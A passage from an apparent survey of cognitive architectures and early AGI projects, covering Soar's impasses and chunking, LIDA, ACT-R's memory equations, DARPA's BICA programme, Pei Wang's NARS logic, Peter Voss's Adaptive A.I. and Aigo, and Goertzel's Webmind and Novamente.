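If no rule gives a reason to prefer either door, the selection procedure cannot choose. This is called an impasse. Soar then creates a subgoal to break the tie, with its own workspace inside working memory. The same five-step cycle runs there, but the subgoal has no direct access to the sensors and motors. The robot's rules simulate going through each door and compare how close the robot would then be to its destination. If the east door would leave it closer, the subgoal returns a preference for that door, the impasse ends and Soar deletes the rest of the temporary work. An impasse can also arise inside a subgoal, which leads to a further subgoal.

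Soar then stores the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the answer to find which facts about the original situation they used. These facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the answer becomes its action. Here the rule might be that if the robot is in this room and its goal is to reach that one, the east door is better. The reasoning did not use the robot's battery level, so the rule applies whatever that level is. The next time the question arises, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse.

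An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator that no rule can carry out directly. If that operator is "fetch the cup", for example, Soar creates a subgoal in which it breaks the task into finding the cup, going to it, picking it up and returning. The General Problem Solver also split goals this way, but Soar does so only when it lacks the knowledge to proceed directly.

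Chunking saves a Soar agent from repeating its reasoning, but it can't supply information that the reasoning lacked. A robot that doesn't know where the doors lead can't find out by simulating a walk through them. For many years Soar had only this learning mechanism and one kind of permanent memory, because its designers wanted as few mechanisms as possible. By 2007, according to the project statement that Wang reproduced, they were reconsidering this approach. They added learning from reward and separate memories for facts and past events, which made Soar more of a multi-part design, as Novamente was from the start.

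### LIDA's competition for attention

LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent, came from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis. Serov (2026) notes in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* that LIDA is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's Global Workspace Theory. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel outside our awareness. We become conscious of something when it wins a competition for attention and becomes available to all the other processes at once.

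LIDA repeats a three-stage cycle. First, it interprets sensor data, recalls related memories and builds a model of the current situation. Second, small programs that each detect one kind of thing gather related pieces of the model into groups called coalitions. Each coalition has a level of activation, roughly its importance at that moment, and LIDA broadcasts the contents of the most active one to all its modules. Third, the broadcast brings up possible actions from the memory for skills, and LIDA selects one. The broadcast also triggers learning, so what LIDA learns depends on which coalition was most active.

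For example, a child might run in front of a robot that is carrying a cup to the kitchen. One coalition contains the kitchen door and the goal of delivering the cup, while another contains the child, the child's direction and the robot's own path. If the coalition about the child has the higher activation, its broadcast brings up actions such as stopping and swerving, and the delivery waits for a later cycle. If the robot gave the child too little activation, it would carry on to the kitchen, and the broadcast mechanism would not prevent this.

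Franklin's group described this cycle as a "cognitive atom". A single cycle is enough for a quick reaction, while planning or weighing a choice takes many. The group put "consciousness" in quotation marks when it listed LIDA's modules, since the word refers to the broadcast's function and doesn't imply that the program experiences anything. The group wanted LIDA to be a cognitive "theory of everything". It also offered the model as a common vocabulary for comparing AGI systems, which later became the basis of a questionnaire.

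### How ACT-R predicts recall

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational". It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and remembered facts that work at the same time. Each module can pass on only one item at a time, through a small store called a buffer. A central set of rules responds only to what is in the buffers, and one rule fires about every 50 milliseconds.

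The "rational" in the name refers to an assumption that Anderson made about evolution. As *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains, he reasoned that evolution has adapted people so well to their surroundings that memory and decision-making should be close to optimal, which greatly reduces the number of mechanisms a theorist has to consider. An optimal memory would make a fact easy to recall when the person is likely to need it. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how the past occurrences of an item predict whether it will come up again, and ACT-R's equation for the "base-level activation" of a fact follows from what they found:

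B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−d)

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth use of the fact, d is the rate of decay (usually 0.5), and Σ sums the terms for all past uses. Suppose a person used a fact 4 seconds ago and 25 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, the terms are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√25 = 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so B is ln(0.7), or about −0.36.

Two further equations use this number, B, to predict behaviour. The chance of recall is 1/(1 + e^(−(B−τ)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise. The time that recall takes is F·e^(−B), where F is a scaling constant. (In the full theory, a fact also gets extra activation if it relates to what the person is thinking about.) The table uses illustrative settings from *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015): a threshold of −2, noise of 0.4 and a scaling constant of 50 milliseconds.

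| Time since the two uses | B | Chance of recall | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 25 seconds | −0.36 | 98% | 71 ms |
| 104 and 125 seconds | −1.67 | 69% | 267 ms |
| 1,004 and 1,025 seconds | −2.77 | 13% | 796 ms |

In this equation the effect of each use fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as human memory does. Brasoveanu reproduces figures from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the nineteenth century and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them. The saving fell from 58% after 20 minutes to 44% after an hour, but only from 25% after 6 days to 21% after 31 days. If people forgot a constant share of what remained each hour, the later drop would have been far larger.

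Anderson and colleagues describe a more demanding test of ACT-R, based on a 1985 experiment by Pirolli and Anderson. For ten days, participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. ACT-R divides the extra activation from "hippie" among all the facts about the hippie, so each fact gets less when there are more of them. With the settings in the paper, recall should take about twice as long when the person and the place each appear in three sentences as when they each appear in one. Four times as much practice should halve the recall time.

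The participants did respond more slowly to the sentences with more links and faster with practice. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986, but practice usually produces a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, and many formulas would fit such a curve well. The model also came long after the data. A stronger point in ACT-R's favor is that the settings for the links came from a different study, so only two constants needed fitting to this one, and neither affects the correlation.

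Another test involved the whole architecture and used a 1997 experiment in which people took 279 milliseconds to respond by hand to the position of an object on a screen, and 445 to respond aloud to the pitch of a tone. When they did both at once, they took hardly any longer, at 283 and 456. An ACT-R model reproduced this because each task needed the central rules only briefly, and at different moments. ACT-R predicts that well-practised tasks that use different senses and muscles will delay each other by at most 50 milliseconds. Later researchers found that a small delay, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, remained even after long practice.

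Newell wanted one theory with fixed machinery, but ACT-R's builders still adjusted some constants for each experiment. The scaling constant F was 890 milliseconds for the hippie sentences, while Brasoveanu cites published models of sentence processing that set it at 460 and 140. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that F varied substantially, though they had found a formula that ties it to the recall threshold. They also mention confusion over how long ACT-R takes to shift visual attention, which was 185 milliseconds in one version and 85 in another because the program divided up the work differently. *Understanding ACT-R* compares the theory unfavourably with the precise mathematics of optimal control, a related theory of how to choose the best actions.

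### Pilots, sailors and soldiers

Soar's largest application was a set of simulated pilots for military training. Between 1992 and 1997, its builders wrote TacAir-Soar for aeroplanes and a sister system for helicopters. The programs flew every kind of US tactical air mission in simulation, changed their missions and chain of command in flight, and communicated in standard military language. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules. In 2004 a related system, MOUTBOT, controlled individual enemies defending a building against trainees.

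Franklin's group built LIDA's predecessor, IDA, for the US Navy around 2000. When sailors near the end of a posting, staff called detailers find them a new one. IDA did this work by emailing the sailor in ordinary English. It looked up the sailor's record and the open jobs in Navy databases, checked them against Navy rules, and weighed the sailor's wishes against the Navy's needs and the cost of moving. IDA already had the competition and the broadcast, and LIDA mainly added learning.

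These programs were useful for complicated jobs, but each did only the job its builders had prepared it for. TacAir-Soar could not have assigned sailors without a new set of rules. Its underlying architecture was general, but a general architecture can run a narrow program, just as a general-purpose computer can. ACT-R's models were narrower still, since most reproduced how people behave in one kind of experiment, such as remembering a list or solving the Towers of Hanoi.

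### DARPA's programme on brain-like architectures

In 2005 these researchers seemed about to get much more money when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). The programme's ultimate goal, according to the call for proposals reproduced in the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), was to create computer models that could "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations".

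People inside the programme described its aims differently. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, the psychologist Randall O'Reilly, who led one of the teams, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". David Gunning, who managed the programme for DARPA, said in the same article that BICA did not aim to build general systems that think like humans. He wanted programs that were very good at particular applications and could apply what they learned to similar ones.

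The first phase began in October 2005 and was due to last about a year. According to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007), DARPA paid eight teams to draw up designs. The University of Maryland's team wanted an agent with many of the abilities of a child and avoided a large initial knowledge base, the opposite of Cyc's approach. George Mason University's *BICA Project* proposed a mixture of symbols and neural networks with a central notion of "self". Laird's and Anderson's universities also took part, as did Numenta.

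The second phase, in which teams would have built and tested the designs, never started. Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, reported that DARPA had set aside about $9.5 million for the first phase and that the second would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. Gunning confirmed by email that the agency had decided against the second phase, and a spokeswoman cited "changing priorities". Route Fifty wrote five months later that the phase was under way, but Gunning's statement is better evidence. DARPA's website was still inviting proposals after the decision, which may explain Route Fifty's mistake.

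O'Reilly called the decision "pretty devastating", but he admitted that progress would have been hard to measure. One idea was to train a program on one video game and then grade it on a new one. This would have been a sensible test of generality, but no BICA team got far enough to take it.

### Had Soar and ACT-R given up on general intelligence?

In statements that Wang collected in 2007, Soar's builders said it should have everything necessary for "the complete suite of cognitive capabilities used by humans", and ACT-R's builders said it was moving towards a system that can perform the full range of human mental tasks. These stated goals conflict with the charge that both projects had given up on general intelligence and settled for modelling small tasks. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) also lists Soar, ACT-R and LIDA among the few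 architectures that explicitly pursue AGI.

A mission statement is easy to write, though, and the charge has some force against ACT-R. Laird (2022) says in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R's primary goal has been to model human behaviour, while Soar's has been to develop general AI agents. A group that mainly aims to match human response times to within a few milliseconds will naturally spend its time on experiments, and it could learn a great deal about people without getting much closer to a general machine.

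Soar is ambitious but has fallen short of its aims. In his introduction to Soar, Laird rates it on 15 abilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He gives it 8 passes, 5 partial passes and 2 failures, for sense of self and common sense. Newell gave Soar a full pass for learning from experience in 1990, but Laird gives it a partial one. He adds that a harsher judge would mark many of the passes as partial, because showing an ability in a few tasks does not prove that it works in all of them.

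Laird's best example of progress is Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011 that learns new tasks from spoken or written instructions. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including the rules, the goal and what a word such as "captured" means in each. But Rosie can't get far without close human guidance, and it can't form new abstract concepts by itself. After 40 years of work, Laird writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Lenat predicted that any system without a large store of everyday knowledge would lack common sense, as this one does.

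### A common model, and help from language models

Newell had hoped for one theory, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that researchers had produced around 300 cognitive architectures. They examined 84 that had at least one practical application, of which 49 were still active, and found over 900 projects that used them. Most of the architectures started after 2000 combine symbols with neural networks or other numerical methods. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out deep learning because they considered it mainly a way to solve practical problems, not a unified model of intelligence, though they expected it to play some role in later architectures.

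In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere of the ACT-R group and Rosenbloom, who had gone on to build an architecture called Sigma, tried to state what their systems had in common. Their Common Model of Cognition has a working memory that connects perception, movement, a memory for skills and a memory for facts. In this model, a mind performs one deliberate step at a time, each lasting about 50 milliseconds in people, and sequences of these steps produce planning and language without a special module for either. The systems still differ in other ways. For example, working memory consists of a few buffers in ACT-R but has no size limit in Soar. Soar's design makes complex agents easier to build but human forgetfulness harder to model. LIDA falls outside the Common Model, and Serov notes that some researchers have proposed LIDA's methods as an alternative foundation.

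Since then, these researchers have begun to use large language models to supply the knowledge that their systems lack. In 2022, Laird and three colleagues published a paper on prompting a language model to help an agent learn tasks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines their use as translators for models in both architectures.

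Ideas have also moved from cognitive architectures to language agents. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as its standard example when discussing how to organise agents that run on language models, and calls the ability to write its own rules Soar's most remarkable form of learning. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces in detail how mechanisms such as the impasse relate to current agents. Serov is sceptical of language models outside text because they learn from fixed data made of discrete symbols, while a robot must handle continuous, changing measurements. Current models that handle images and sound weaken this objection, though most still don't keep learning after training.

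*CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, closely integrates Soar with a language model. When Soar reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to the language model, which provides general knowledge where Soar used to get stuck. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule, so Soar doesn't have to query the model again and can show which rule led to a recommendation. Laird claims that a chunked rule correctly reflects the reasoning behind it, but if the language model's answer is wrong, chunking will also make that mistake a permanent rule.

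## NARS and Adaptive A.I.: two small projects built on one core method

Soar's learned rules are permanent, but Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to have no permanent beliefs. It has no axioms, which are statements that a logic accepts as true and never questions. According to a biography from Digital Futures, Wang has worked on the system since the mid-1980s and joined Temple University in Philadelphia in 2001. In December of that year, Peter Voss, who had built up and sold a software company in South Africa, founded Adaptive A.I. (also known as a2i2). According to *About Peter Voss*, he wanted to build a general-purpose AI engine that could earn enough to cover its costs.

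Wang and Voss both thought a general mind could develop from one core method, without millions of hand-written facts or a large set of specialised parts. Wang's core was a logic, and Voss's was a network of patterns learned through the senses.

### Intelligence as adaptation

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under these conditions, a system has fixed memory and processing power, and new problems can arrive at any moment. Some are urgent, and they may be unlike anything the system has met before. An ordinary program avoids these conditions because a programmer found a method in advance and lets it run until it finishes. Wang's definition includes a clumsy system that improves with experience but excludes even the strongest chess program if it never learns from its games.

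Other researchers objected that Wang's definition leaves out too much. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, wanted a wider one. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply from Cambridge, proposed giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Wang's definition has the awkward consequence that NARS can count as intelligent without being good at anything, so poor results are only weak evidence against it.

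The definition also determines what kind of logic the system needs. If its knowledge is always insufficient, any belief may turn out to be wrong, and the system must be able to change it. Mathematical logic doesn't work this way, because it was made for proofs, in which a theorem stays true as long as the axioms don't change. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (2021), Wang therefore treats a statement as true to the degree that it agrees with the system's experience so far. NARS adjusts its beliefs by arithmetic instead of relying on staff to enter exceptions by hand, as Cyc does.

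### Two numbers for every belief

Wang's lecture notes, *NARS as an AGI*, use the statement "Ravens are black". A black raven is evidence for it, a raven of any other colour is evidence against it, and things that aren't ravens don't matter. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the amount of all evidence, the belief has two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺/w

c = w/(w + k)

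The constant k stands for a fixed amount of future evidence, and confidence is the ratio of the evidence seen so far to the total after k more observations. Suppose the system has seen four ravens, three of them black, and k = 1. Then f = 3/4 = 0.75 and c = 4/5 = 0.8. One more raven would change the frequency to 0.8 if it was black and to 0.6 if it wasn't. If the system had seen 300 black ravens out of 400, f would still be 0.75, but c would be 0.998 and the next raven would make almost no difference. Confidence therefore measures how well the frequency would hold up against new evidence, not how likely the statement is to be true, so a belief with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.998 is a firm denial.

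Wang's numbers have a defined meaning, unlike the certainty numbers that Cyc's team abandoned, but somebody still has to supply them for facts that a user types in. In his 2021 examples, every typed fact has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. With k = 1, that confidence corresponds to nine observations, but no such observations were made.

The constant k also affects how the system chooses between options. The *NARS as an AGI* notes on inference compare an option that has worked n times out of n with one that has worked 19 times out of 20. NARS prefers the option with the higher midpoint in the range where its frequency could soon lie. With k = 1, six successes out of six tie exactly with 19 out of 20, and seven out of seven win. With k = 10, an option with no failures needs 16 out of 16 to win. A larger k makes the system more cautious about short records, and Wang's theory doesn't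 specify one correct value.

### One step of reasoning

Most NARS rules take two beliefs that share a term and produce a third. Wang's 2021 paper illustrates three of them with a bird called Tweety. Every premise below has f = 1.0 and c = 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds; birds are animals | Robins are animals | 1.0 | 0.81 |
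| Induction | Tweety is a robin; Tweety is yellow | Robins are yellow | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow; Tweety is yellow | Tweety is a goldfinch | 1.0 | 0.45 |

In the deduction, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the induction, 0.81 is the amount of evidence, a little less than one full observation, so the confidence is 0.81/(0.81 + 1), or about 0.45. Even if both premises were certain, one case could not raise it above 0.5, a limit that Wang also gives in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Philosophers since David Hume have asked what could justify inferring something about all robins from one robin. Wang answers that the conclusion only summarises past experience and has a number showing how weak its support is.

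Tweety can't be both a robin and a goldfinch, but the abduction rule uses only its two premises, so NARS has to handle the conflict in a later step. Another rule, revision, then pools the evidence. Suppose NARS has inferred with a confidence of 0.73 that Tweety is an animal, and then receives a report with a confidence of 0.9 that Tweety is not. With k = 1, these confidences correspond to about 2.7 observations for the statement and 9 against. The new frequency is 2.7/11.7, or 0.23, and the confidence is 11.7/12.7, or 0.92. Most of the evidence is now against Tweety being an animal, and the confidence is higher than before because there is more evidence in total.

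NARS then revises the beliefs that led to the mistaken conclusion. The frequency of "birds are animals" falls from 1.0 to 0.93, and that of "robins are birds" to 0.96. A person would probably reject the confident but false report about one bird and keep believing that birds are animals by definition. NARS slightly weakens that belief because it doesn't treat definitions differently from other beliefs.

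Each of these steps draws a conclusion and changes what the system knows, so Wang describes reasoning and learning as the same process in NARS. The system has no separate training phase.

### Dividing limited time

Every conclusion can combine with many others, so NARS can never take all the steps open to it. Wang's solution resembles the way an operating system runs many programs on one processor. NARS groups its beliefs under concepts, along with its tasks, which are statements to absorb, questions to answer and goals to achieve. Each item has a priority. The system repeats a short cycle:

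1. It picks a concept from a store called a "bag", in which concepts with higher priority have a better chance of selection.
2. It picks a task and a belief from that concept in the same way.
3. It applies whichever rules fit the pair and derives new tasks.
4. It puts some of the new tasks into memory, adjusts the priorities and starts again.

A robot running on NARS might be considering whether Tweety is an animal when the robot's battery runs low. The battery becomes the more urgent task and takes most of the following cycles, while the Tweety question gets only an occasional one. The robot may give a quick answer and later change it. If the question's priority falls too far, the robot may never answer, even though it has all the necessary facts.

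The same question can also lead to a different answer on another day, because the priorities will have changed. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, regard this as normal for a mind, since people don't solve a problem in exactly the same way twice. But it is a drawback for anyone who has to test the system or depend on it. The answers NARS gives depend heavily on how it sets its priorities, and this part is less settled than the logic. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, lists the control mechanism as one of the two main things still under development.

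### Does the logic need probability theory?

Many specialists in uncertain reasoning think that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. One of their main reasons is the Dutch book argument: someone whose beliefs break those laws can judge a set of bets acceptable even though it is certain to lose money. Wang didn't derive his rules from probability theory. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains that he began with an idealised logic for a system that knows enough, in which statements are either true or false, and adapted it to limited knowledge by extending "and", "or" and "not" to numbers between 0 and 1. This can be done in more than one way. Multiplying two numbers and taking the smaller one both agree with "and" when the numbers are 0 or 1, but taking the smaller would give "robins are animals" a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.81.

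Wang (2011) replies that probability theory has its own gap, because a single degree of belief doesn't contain the information needed to revise it. A value of 0.75 might come from 4 ravens or from 400, and the next raven should matter much more in the first case. This is a good objection to storing one probability per belief, but a weaker one against statisticians who store a whole distribution over the possible frequencies, since the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. In simple counting, the two approaches can give the same result. The midpoint that NARS uses to choose between options is (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), and with k = 2 this is the rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from probability theory in the eighteenth century. The approaches differ mainly over longer chains of inference.

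Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson add that logic and probability theory are standards for highly idealised situations, so departures from them aren't always mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active graduate, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks the laws of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* reinterprets such results as what to expect from a mind that must adapt with limited knowledge and time.

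No real system can keep all its beliefs consistent, but that doesn't show that Wang's shortcuts are better than others, such as approximate probability calculations. A fair test would give both methods the same evidence and the same time, then compare their accuracy. The paper by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson is a position paper and contains no such experiment.

### NARS in use

*From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang's paper for the 2006 Bethesda workshop, describes his plan to extend the system in stages. The logic now has nine levels. The first deals with statements such as "robins are birds". Later levels add sets, if-then rules, time and action, and the ninth covers self-monitoring. Programmers can use an open-source version, OpenNARS, or OpenNARS for Applications, a faster related system for practical work.

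*Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists uses of NARS in medical diagnosis, heart procedures and recommendations for online shoppers. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), Hugo Latapie and colleagues describe work for the network equipment company Cisco, and believe they were the first to apply NARS to reasoning about live images. Kyongsik Yun and colleagues used NARS in a NASA project, described in *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022). Their system uses the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles to warn emergency crews.

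Wang describes his team's applied projects as hybrids of NARS and other techniques, such as neural networks. These projects show that NARS can be a useful component, but they don't test his larger claim that one technique can perform all the functions of a mind.

His ideas have also influenced AERA, another AGI project, whose system builds small models of cause and effect from its experience. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a paper by AERA's builders, adopts the assumption of limited knowledge and resources and calls Wang "virtually alone" in championing it.

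A small group of researchers was still extending NARS in 2026. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a language for programming NARS agents that covers the first eight levels of NARS's logic. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* identifies a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension to remove it. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) offers a benchmark for translating ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. The benchmark includes only problems that NARS answered correctly when given the translation, so it can measure how well another program translates but not how often NARS reasons correctly.

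### Voss's plan to start with animals

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as the ability, at least in principle, to learn anything. He judged a system by how well it acquired knowledge rather than how much it had. He thought Cyc could not acquire knowledge by itself. He also doubted that facts about cats and dogs could mean much to a computer that had never encountered an animal, a difficulty philosophers call the symbol grounding problem.

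His engine therefore learned from a continuous stream of perception. It sensed its surroundings and acted on them through software "probes", and stored everything it learned in a single network. A probe turned part of a scene into a list of numbers for features such as colour and size. If the list was close enough to a stored pattern, the network merged the two. Otherwise it could add a new pattern. It also deleted patterns that proved unimportant. Links joined patterns that occurred together or in sequence, so that recognising one made the others easier to recognise. Other links joined patterns to actions, and feedback strengthened or weakened them. One probe monitored the engine itself, so that the engine could adjust settings such as its learning rate.

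Most neural networks of the time had a fixed structure and learned from prepared examples with known answers. Voss's network was meant to grow new connections and keep learning while in use.

Voss wanted to reach roughly animal-level intelligence first and leave language, formal logic and robotics for later. He argued that the genetic differences between humans and higher animals are small and that evolution crossed the gap quickly, so most of the difficulty must lie in the kind of learning that apes and young children already do. He also thought rich senses weren't essential, since Helen Keller was deaf and blind but became highly intelligent. He considered a simple two-dimensional virtual world enough for the early tests.

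The later stages may be harder than this argument suggests. Keller had a human brain, and a small genetic difference can have large effects. Apes learn well but have never developed a language like ours. Voss acknowledged that his view was controversial. His list of future work included deduction, language and problem-solving methods, which make up much of what people usually mean by intelligence.

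### What Adaptive A.I. showed and what it kept secret

Voss proposed three tests for the same engine. As a security monitor, it would learn what a building normally looked like, look more closely when something changed, and distinguish minor problems from serious ones. As a sight assistant, it would move a virtual eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects. As a maze explorer, it would learn which objects helped or harmed it and find its way to hidden rewards. Voss acknowledged that other programs had already done all these things, but argued that the achievement would be to do them without task-specific programming.

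But Voss withheld some of the algorithms, including details of the central method for learning patterns, because the company owned them. The chapter reports that a prototype on an ordinary PC could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features, which is evidence of a working pattern store. The chapter gives no scores for the three tests.

Wang's list of representative AGI work includes only projects with ample technical publications, and it omits both Adaptive A.I. and its successor, Aigo. Voss told Futurism, in *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, that selling the technology had helped to validate the approach. Sales show that customers found a product useful, but not whether its abilities came from learning or from rules that engineers had added.

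An outsider could still judge the system without seeing its code, by inventing new tasks and watching whether the engine learned them with no programmer intervening. Voss fairly noted in 2002 that there were no agreed tests of low-level general intelligence, but he did publish results on three tests of his own.

### From call centres to Aigo

Adaptive A.I. finished its first engine in 2008, and Voss launched a company called Smart Action to sell the technology, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. As the commercial work took over, "our AGI research was essentially halted", he told Futurism. Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22* takes its title from the conflict between earning money and doing research. In 2014 Voss formed AGI Innovations, with $4 million in funding, to build a new engine over 30 months.

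His next company, Aigo, repeated the pattern. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss recalls that a prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, after which the company turned to call centres. To make the product reliable, his team added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business, and he admits that they knowingly entered the "Narrow AI Trap". The host of Intel's podcast InTechnology named the retailer 1-800-Flowers as a user of the resulting chatbot. Voss says the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million.

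In late 2024 the company returned to research. Its engineers removed the hand-written rules and restored vision and other senses, which suggests that the product had moved far from the original design. In 2002 the plan was for language to come after animal-level perception, but the team now teaches the system roughly as one would teach a child from the age of three, with language from the start. About half of the 12 staff write lessons and tests for it. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a notice for a talk Voss gave that February, describes the engine as on its way to full human-level intelligence.

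Voss says the system has reached the language and reasoning ability of a child of three or four, after less than ten person-years of work and without any spending on cloud computing for training. If so, it learned from far less data than a language model needs. *The Secret is Out* mentions company benchmarks and standard cognitive tests but gives no scores from either. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that statistical systems such as ChatGPT have no clear path to AGI, and Voss still thinks such systems can't reach it because they don't absorb new knowledge as they go. These systems are nevertheless well beyond a four-year-old in language and reasoning.

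He now says that about 50 more people could finish the work in 18 to 24 months, because only engineering problems remain. Voss (2006) also said that no fundamental technology was missing, and he expected then to need three to six years.

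## Novamente: combining many algorithms in one system

In about 1998 Wang joined the opposite kind of project, becoming the first paid employee of Webmind Inc., a New York company where Ben Goertzel wanted to build a thinking machine from many methods at once. Wang's logic became one of those methods. Webmind closed in April 2001. Goertzel and some of its engineers then started Novamente, keeping the aim but rebuilding most of the system.

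### Three years at Webmind

Goertzel, a mathematician who had taught at several universities, started the company in early 1997 with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. It was first called Intelligenesis. Rogers, writing in the trade press, described its plan to sell software that would read the news and help traders predict the markets. The founders hoped the sales would pay for the thinking machine.

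A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. He had begun with a theory in which a mind is a population of small agents, each detecting patterns in the others. By 1999 the team had added specialised agents for reasoning, language, evolutionary search and motivation, and the program had become so unwieldy that they rewrote its core. Goertzel gave the rewrite to a team in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin, a student he had found through an online job advertisement. At one point the Brazilian office had 60 of the company's 130 staff.

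Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the team could find good values only by running many experiments, which the system was too slow to allow. One engineer had just rewritten the core of the thinking process in about 5,000 lines of C, compared with more than 750,000 lines of Java for the whole system, when the money ran out. The bankruptcy notice from Webmind Inc. gave mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date.

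None of Webmind's main products ran on the full engine, though the market predictor and a program for sorting texts into categories used pieces of it. The predictor proved almost impossible to sell, and the company turned to sorting texts, hoping this product would sell more easily and take less time to finish than the thinking machine. The team had also tried to make the engine learn language by extracting patterns from text. This worked badly, so they fell back on grammatical rules written by linguists. Language models later succeeded with the same basic idea of extracting patterns from text, using far more text and computing power.

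According to *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), the new team had eight people, five of them in Brazil. Goertzel had concluded that Webmind's AI team, with up to 45 people, had been too big. He could offer recruits shares but no salary. The new team kept Webmind's broad approach but wrote its system mostly in C, managed memory differently and changed how facts and procedures related to each other. About 20% of the new system existed at the time.

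### One network for every method

Pennachin and Goertzel want to combine logic, probability, neural networks and evolution because, in their view, each captures some aspect of the mind especially well. They propose storing knowledge in one common form and rewriting each method to work on it directly. They reject the more obvious design, in which each method has its own module and the modules exchange results, because the methods are too different. For example, if a neural network recognises a ball and sends a logic program the label "ball", the logic program gets no information about which features the network relied on or how close the decision was. In building Novamente, they found that adapting the methods to a common form meant reinventing most of them.

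In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a paper from about 2007, Goertzel thinks that engineers must design every part in detail with the whole system in view, and that any project connecting the best existing components from different teams is unlikely to succeed.

Engineers have to test the methods again after rewriting them. They know roughly what a standard evolutionary algorithm can do, but not how well it will work once it shares its data with an unfamiliar logic. The claim about separate components also looks too strong now. Agents built on language models use search engines, calculators and other programs that separate teams wrote, and their builders could connect these programs with ordinary text and code instead of redesigning them. A common medium may still be necessary, since a single model does most of the interpreting in these agents.

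Novamente's algorithms shared a network of nodes and links, which the team called Atoms. A node could represent a concept, a perception, a number or a procedure. A link could record a logical relation, such as one concept falling under another, or that two Atoms tended to be useful at the same time. Most Atoms did not correspond to any English word. Each Atom had a truth value, made up of a probability and an amount of evidence, and scores for its short-term and long-term importance. The system stored skills as small programs in a language called Combo and could translate between these programs and the network.

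If a simulated infant had to learn to fetch a ball, the design would divide the work roughly like this:

1. A pattern-finding process notices that rewards tend to follow when the ball reaches the teacher.
2. The logic infers that delivering the ball would probably earn a reward, which makes delivery a subgoal.
3. The program-evolving method searches for a sequence of movements that achieves the subgoal.
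4. The attention system gives more computing time to the Atoms involved, and less to everything else.

Each process adds its results to the network, where the others can use them.

### Probabilistic deduction

The logic was called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Goertzel explains in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024) that PLN began as an attempt to capture the main strengths of NARS within ordinary probability theory. Like NARS, PLN gives each statement two numbers, but in PLN the first is an estimated probability and the second reflects how narrow the range of plausible values for that probability is.

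PLN also stores a probability for each term, meaning the share of all objects in the current context that the term covers. NARS has nothing like this. PLN's standard rule for deduction uses these shares to infer how many As are Cs from how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs:

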